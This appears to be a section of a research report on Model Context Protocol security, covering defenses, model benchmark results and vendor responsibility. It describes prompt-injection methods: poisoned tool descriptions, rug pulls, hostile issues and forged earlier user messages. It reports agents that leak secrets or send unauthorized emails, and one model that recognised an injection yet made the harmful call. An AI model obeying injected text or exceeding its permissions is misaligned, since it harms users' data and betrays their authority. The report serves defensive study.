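*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) suggests adding three fields to registry records: a hash of the tool schemas, a link to a scan report and the date of the last scan. A hash would let a client detect a mismatch, but a reviewer would still need the full text to judge its content.

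The same paper proposes a public log of tool schemas, modeled on the logs that record websites' security certificates. Developers would submit each version of a schema when they deploy it. The log would be append-only, so its operator could add entries but couldn't alter or remove old ones without leaving evidence.

Suppose the weather server sends a clean definition to scanners and a poisoned one to Claude Desktop. Before using the definition, the client computes its hash and requests proof that the log contains a matching entry. The client rejects the poisoned version unless the developer has submitted it to the log, where anyone can find it.

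The proof is short because such logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. For n entries, it needs at most

⌈log₂ n⌉

hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. A log with 72,606 entries, the number of version records in Kraishan's census, would need no more than 17.

Somebody still has to read the entries in the public log, because a scanner may miss a poisoned description there just as it would on a live server. A company that legitimately gives administrators more tools than guests would need a log entry for each version, and the full text might reveal tools that the company wants to keep private. A dishonest log operator could also show different histories to different clients, so independent monitors would have to compare what they receive.

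The table compares a signature with a log that publishes complete definitions.

| Threat | Signature | Public log |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor poses as another company | Stops it, if the client requires that company's key | Does not stop it, but the company can find the copy |
| An attacker without the developer's key changes a definition | Stops it | Exposes it, if the attacker submits the change |
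| A developer sends some clients a poisoned definition | No | Exposes it |
| A tool's behavior changes under the same definition | No | No |
| A tool result contains an injection | No | No |

The paper presents the log and the registry fields as design directions rather than validated solutions. Both would need more detailed specifications and a review by the MCP community.

### Labels for tools and results

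Tool results need a different kind of record because they don't exist until the server replies. *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, a proposal also known as SEP-1913, would let servers attach labels to results. Developers at GitHub and OpenAI wrote it to address gaps they had found while running MCP in their products. According to a summary in the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Resolution*, the labels would identify sensitive or private data, content from the outside world, suspected malicious activity and the source of the data. They could apply to single items in a mixed result and would stay with the data as it moved through an agent's session.

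These labels could have helped in the GitHub demonstration. GitHub's server has a record of who filed each issue and which repositories are private, so it could have labeled the hostile issue as outside content and the owner's files as private. Once both were in the session, the host could have blocked the public pull request or asked the user about it. The attacker couldn't have removed the labels, because the attacker wrote only the issue.

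This would be more precise than toxic-flow analysis, which gives the same warning whether or not the agent has read anything from a stranger. The advantage would be smaller for the support agent, because every ticket comes from outside and would carry the same label.

A malicious server can label its output falsely. Kosman's calculator, for example, could have labeled its false error message as harmless output of its own. A host can still use labels from unknown servers if it follows only those that add restrictions. False labels can then inconvenience the user but can't loosen any restrictions.

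In their March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol describe the limits of annotations in similar terms. They add that annotations don't enforce anything or make a model resist prompt injection, so a guarantee against data theft has to come from network controls or a sandbox. An annotation on one tool also can't show how dangerous that tool is in combination with others.

The maintainers still see several uses for annotations. A host can ask for confirmation before a destructive action, or skip confirmation for a read-only tool from a trusted server. A company can base its rules on annotations from servers it runs. A policy engine can combine annotations with other evidence, for example to block tools that reach external systems once the agent has read private data.

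MCP has had tool annotations since March 2025, but many servers omit them. The maintainers report that no client lets users filter tools by annotation or shows annotations in its approval requests. They name GitHub's read-only mode as the closest thing in use, and about 17% of users turn it on.

The maintainers suggest asking whether each new annotation is a hint or a contract. They say an annotation that is useful only when it is true belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. Labels on results pass this test when the server is honest and the attacker is an outsider, but fail it as protection against a malicious server.

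SEP-1913 was still a draft in April 2026, according to the charter of the Model Context Protocol's interest group on tool annotations. The list of changes in the July revision doesn't include it. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification, and it still considers it an open question whether results should carry annotations. A member of the group, kapil8811, has submitted an experimental Python library for the labels. Its description covers software tests but not attacks, so the labels' effect on attack success remains unmeasured.

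### AttestMCP and its measured effect

Maloyan and Namiot did measure the effect of their own proposal, AttestMCP. It combines four main features:

- certificates that state which MCP features a server may use
- a code on each message that proves which server sent it
- a label on every sampling request that names the server
- the user's approval before data passes from one server to another

They added these features to a client and repeated their attacks.

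| Attack route | Success without AttestMCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Injection in a resource | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Tool response | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| From one server to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling request | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| All attacks | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per message, which is negligible beside the time that a model takes to respond.

The reductions are large, but the paper doesn't show which feature produced them. A certificate or a message code leaves the injected text unchanged, so much of the effect probably comes from the approval rule. A host could apply that rule today without changing MCP.

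The 8.7% success rate for attacks between servers is also doubtful. In a separate test of isolation levels, Maloyan and Namiot got exactly this rate by forbidding all data flow between servers, but agents then completed only 61.8% of their tasks. With AttestMCP's default, which is to ask the user, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks. The paper doesn't explain why the attack success rate reported for AttestMCP is so much lower than the rate for its own default setting. Maloyan and Namiot also assumed that users would review every request carefully, and they didn't test attackers who adapted to the defense.

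The certificates have the same weakness as ETDI's signatures. Under the proposal, companies such as Anthropic and Cursor would issue them after checking that a developer controls a web domain or a package account. The developer of `postmark-mcp` controlled his own npm account, so he could have passed this check. His certificate would have helped after Koi exposed him, because the proposal calls for emergency revocation within four hours. Clients that checked for revoked certificates could then have refused to use copies already installed.

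### Adoption and compatibility

A security feature that older software can ignore protects a connection only if both the server and the client use it. If 30% of servers and 30% of clients support signatures, and support on one side is independent of the other, the protected share of connections is

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%.

In the meantime, AttestMCP lets clients accept unsigned servers with a warning, ask the user each time or reject them. Maloyan and Namiot expect that users will choose to accept them if most servers remain unsigned, which would cancel the protection. A client can at least remember which servers have presented certificates and warn the user if one stops, but this doesn't help with a malicious server that never had a certificate.

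The maintainers could make signatures mandatory. They have been willing to break compatibility before, when they removed sessions in the July revision without a transition period. But that change affected few developers. In a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source server repositories, Alexander found that 90% never referred to the session identifier and only 2.5% used it to store application data. Mandatory signatures would require every developer, including volunteers, to create a key, keep it safe and replace it if it were stolen.

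The maintainers' post also describes a split among users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmation requests as friction and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than MCP offers. The post suggests that these companies add their own labels now, without waiting for a new revision, in the custom metadata field that MCP messages already have. An organization that runs both the client and the server can enforce those labels. Other companies' clients won't recognize them, so this works for internal tools but not for a server downloaded from a stranger.

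## The case for relying on the model and the host application

The model and the host can protect a user now, without waiting for other developers to adopt signatures or labels. Their main advantage over a proxy is access to the whole task: the user's request, the conversation so far and the calls to every tool, including built-in ones. Suppose the customer-support agent reads a ticket and then tries to email a list of customers to a stranger. The call is correctly formatted and uses a permitted tool, but it has nothing to do with answering the ticket. A model with good judgment can detect this, and the host can prompt an employee for approval before the email is sent.

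This defense also applies to every route hostile text can take to the model. The poisoned description that a server sends only to its victims, the false error message and the stranger's bug report all end up in the same context. A model that reliably ignored such text would make these attacks harmless, even if a scanner missed them. Such a model wouldn't have helped against `postmark-mcp`, whose extra line of code copied emails without involving the model.

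Some evidence suggests that context helps models refuse unauthorized requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, told three models that they could act on certain requests from one sender, then had that sender ask for something outside the permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests. When the conversation already contained some legitimate requests from the same sender, the rate fell to 7.0%. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%.

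In another experiment, a colleague's email made two requests, one that was permitted and one that required messaging an outsider without approval. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases, but never when the user had stated that outside messages needed approval. The same statement reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%. A host that lets users set such limits and keeps them in the model's context can therefore prevent many mistakes, though neither experiment included an attacker.

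### The same attacks on 18 models

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested what models do when a tool is hostile. They ran all 9,720 combinations of 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. OpenAI's plain API, the baseline, is counted as one of the 12 frameworks.

In each cell, the agent had a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, and a malicious server with the poisoned tools. A shared folder contained a planted secret. A simulated user sent the agent one harmless request. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's machine and logged whatever reached it.

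An attack counted as successful if the agent read the planted file, issued a call containing the secret or the attacker's address, or contacted the attacker's machine. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 cells that ran without an error, but the evidence of harm varied.

| Strongest evidence | Cells | Share of 9,215 |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's machine received the secret | 255 | 2.8% |
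| The attacker's machine received a request without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent issued a harmful call, but nothing reached the attacker's machine | 1,371 | 14.9% |

The 22.9% is therefore not a rate of theft. However, the last row includes 1,067 cells in which the agent called a tool on the malicious server. In the test, that tool only recorded the call and returned a dummy reply. A real attacker running the server would have received whatever the agent put in the call, so the 2.8% probably understates how often data would have been lost.

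The choice of model made by far the largest difference. The table shows eight of the 18.

| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
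| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as its predecessor. A company that replaces its model can't assume the new one is safer. A model's rank also doesn't carry over to other attacks. DeepSeek-R1 did well here, yet it leaked data in 45 of 60 runs when Zhao, Hou and colleagues put the injection in outside content.

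Recognizing an attack doesn't always prevent it either. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten cells, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

No framework inspects tool descriptions on purpose, and nine of the 12 had almost the same success rate, between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for incidental reasons:

- **Pydantic AI (16.6%)** refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios before the model was involved. In its remaining cells, attacks succeeded 25% of the time, about as often as elsewhere.
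- **AG2 (4.6%)** rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed.
- **smolagents (34.4%)** presents tools to the model as program code, which seems to make the model less cautious.

A second full run changed the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so the results are stable. But the attacks were fixed and drew on published techniques, so some models may have encountered similar ones in training. Each test also consisted of a single user request, whereas a real agent may work through a long conversation. The 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 is best read as its failure rate on known attacks, with one attempt each.

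### Attackers who keep trying

Developers now publish tests in which the attacker gets several attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results, in which attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, but the benchmark comes from Gray Swan, a security company.

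If the 15 attempts were independent, a 0.2% chance of success on each would give a 3.0% chance of at least one success, and 0.5% would give 7.2%. The measured rates are lower. Presumably every attempt fails in some scenarios while others are easier to break, so the formula for independent attempts overstates how much attackers gain by retrying against these models.

The application around the model matters as much as the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% of attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded without additional safeguards, and 0.5% succeeded with them. The same model had failed in only 1.5% of Shaikh and Montaruli's cells. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. If those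 scenarios are independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at the 95% level).

Safeguards differ widely in quality. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, its old safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. Persistent attacks can also defeat safeguards. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, 200 attempts produced a breach 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

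OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to injections in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, about an eighteenfold reduction in successful attacks. The tests came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so a different kind of attacker might do better. The figure isn't comparable with Gray Swan's because the attacks differ.

These large improvements weaken any argument that rests on how easily models were fooled in 2025, but they don't show that the remaining failures will disappear. OpenAI itself said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully "solved" (Nolan, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025).

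### Why some attacks may always work

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better models can't remove the problem completely. They reject the usual view of prompt injection as an instruction hidden in data. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of the department has approved it. The email may contain no suspicious instruction, and the right response depends on whether the approval is genuine. An agent will turn down real approvals if it ignores all such statements and pay out on forged ones if it believes them.

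The formal argument compares two situations. In one, the approval is genuine and the agent should act. In the other, an attacker has forged it, and everything the agent can observe is the same. The agent must then act with the same probability p in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p, so

P(attack succeeds) + P(legitimate request blocked) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

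An agent that accepts 95% of genuine approvals will also accept 95% of the forgeries it can't distinguish from them. Similarly, a scanner can't distinguish between two servers that give it identical answers, and greater intelligence doesn't help in either case.

The argument assumes that the agent cannot verify the claim. If it can look up the approval in the company's records or ask the department head, it can tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish that indistinguishable cases will always exist. They expect such cases to become common as agents work more independently, because each kind of check covers only some claims and an attacker can invent others. This is a forecast about how people will use agents, which the proof doesn't address.

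The trade-off also doesn't apply to every attack. An agent can refuse to send a private login key to a weather service without becoming less useful, because no honest weather service needs one. The argument is strongest for ordinary office work, where a fraudulent request can look exactly like a routine one.

To test this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian attacked an email assistant that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had permission only to read and summarize. Their original emails made it send a message in 0.67% of cases. They then had the same model write new attack emails, in three series of up to 15 attempts with feedback after each attempt. The new attacks succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as real permission. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models, at rates from 63.3% for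 GPT-5.4 to 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The test counted any email the agent sent as a successful attack, even a harmless acknowledgment, so it measured how often an agent exceeds its permission rather than how often it leaks data. The attacker also knew the assistant's standing instructions. Still, a low success rate for fixed attacks did not reliably predict what an adaptive attacker could achieve, as in Nasr and colleagues' tests of published defenses.

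Training against injections may not help with this kind of deception. SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, sent unauthorized emails in 85% to 88% of cases, compared with 50% to 54% for the ordinary version. This may be because the training taught the model to avoid certain wording rather than to consider what the user had permitted.

### What the user is asked to approve

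A host can resolve many of these doubtful cases by asking the user, who knows whether a quoted message is genuine. This works only if the request shows what is about to happen and the user reads it.

The first condition often fails. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* found that MCP doesn't require the text in an approval window to match the text the model receives. Cursor's dialog for confirming individual tool calls had a similar flaw, which hid the stolen keys in Beurer-Kellner and Fischer's demonstration.

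Reviewing tool calls is more useful than reviewing tool descriptions if the host displays every argument in full. A user can notice a private key in a date field without understanding how a description misled the model. But an email to a plausible address is much harder to recognize as suspicious. The agent may also justify the call with the same false claim that misled it, and the user is then likely to make the same mistake.

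Song and colleagues' interviews and the usage statistics on automatic approval both suggest that many users stop checking tool calls before approving them, but neither measures how many harmful calls users would approve. Measuring that would require an experiment that hides real attacks among ordinary requests.

Users' attention probably fades because harmful requests are so rare. If an agent makes 50 calls a day and one call in 10,000 is harmful, a user who has to confirm every call will see one harmful request every 200 days on average. Suppose the host asks only before actions that send data out or can't be undone, and that these make up two of the 50 calls. If the harmful call is always among them, the user reads only two requests a day, and one in 400 is harmful. A host can identify these actions only if it knows what each tool does, which again depends on accurate metadata.

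### Who is responsible for checking

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations whose software passes on poisoned text or accepts changed tools. The organizations rejected all five, for reasons that place the responsibility elsewhere.

The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied that the protection against rug pulls is "host-side review of tool calls". This works when a person reviews each call and the harm is visible in its arguments, but not when an agent runs unattended or when a server like `postmark-mcp` does harm after receiving a normal-looking call.

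LangChain, whose framework had 126 million downloads a month, said its library should pass on information exactly as it receives it and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". This is reasonable, since a library's maintainers don't know which servers a developer trusts, and altering descriptions could break legitimate tools. The position holds if the application's developer adds the missing checks. But a warning in a popular library would reach many developers who never write their own checks.

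LangChain also rejected a second report, about tool inputs that skip the check against their declared schema, saying the software was working as intended. This rejection is harder to defend, because checking an input against a schema requires no judgment about anyone's intentions.

Microsoft's reply concerned AutoGen, a separate project from the AG2 framework used in the experiment. Microsoft said that an attacker "must already control the MCP server", and that AutoGen's documentation describes these servers as trusted. Haystack's developer, deepset, likewise called the behavior "trusted configuration behavior" and expects users to vet a server as they would any outside service, but it agreed to explain this more clearly in its documentation.

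A company is justified in placing this kind of trust in a server that it wrote itself, or that it reviewed and pinned to one version. Copying an entry from a public registry into a configuration file is not enough to justify it. Even a trustworthy server can return text written by a stranger, as GitHub's MCP server did.

Each reply makes sense for some deployments, but an application can easily be one that none of the replies covers. A developer may build on LangChain, install a server from a registry and let the agent run without confirmation. The model is then the only remaining defense, and Shaikh and Montaruli note that no model provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection.

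*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May 2026, assigns most of the security work to the organizations that adopt MCP. It criticizes the protocol for leaving access control, logging and approval to whoever implements it. It also warns that an approved server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without the user having to approve the change.

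None of the nine recommendations in the NSA's guidance relies on the model to resist an attack. The NSA advises organizations to separate tools that handle public data from those that handle sensitive data, run tools in sandboxes, filter outgoing connections, and log every call with its exact parameters. It also advises them to treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if they have vetted the tool. It recommends caution with MCP proxies because they are still immature. The scanning it recommends is mainly a search of the organization's own network for exposed or unauthorized servers, which is a different task from judging tool descriptions.

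An organization is well placed to do this work because it knows which data is sensitive and which servers it needs. But following the advice requires a security team. Someone who installs a weather server at home is unlikely to configure an outgoing proxy or read logs, so their protection depends largely on the host's default settings and the model that comes with it.
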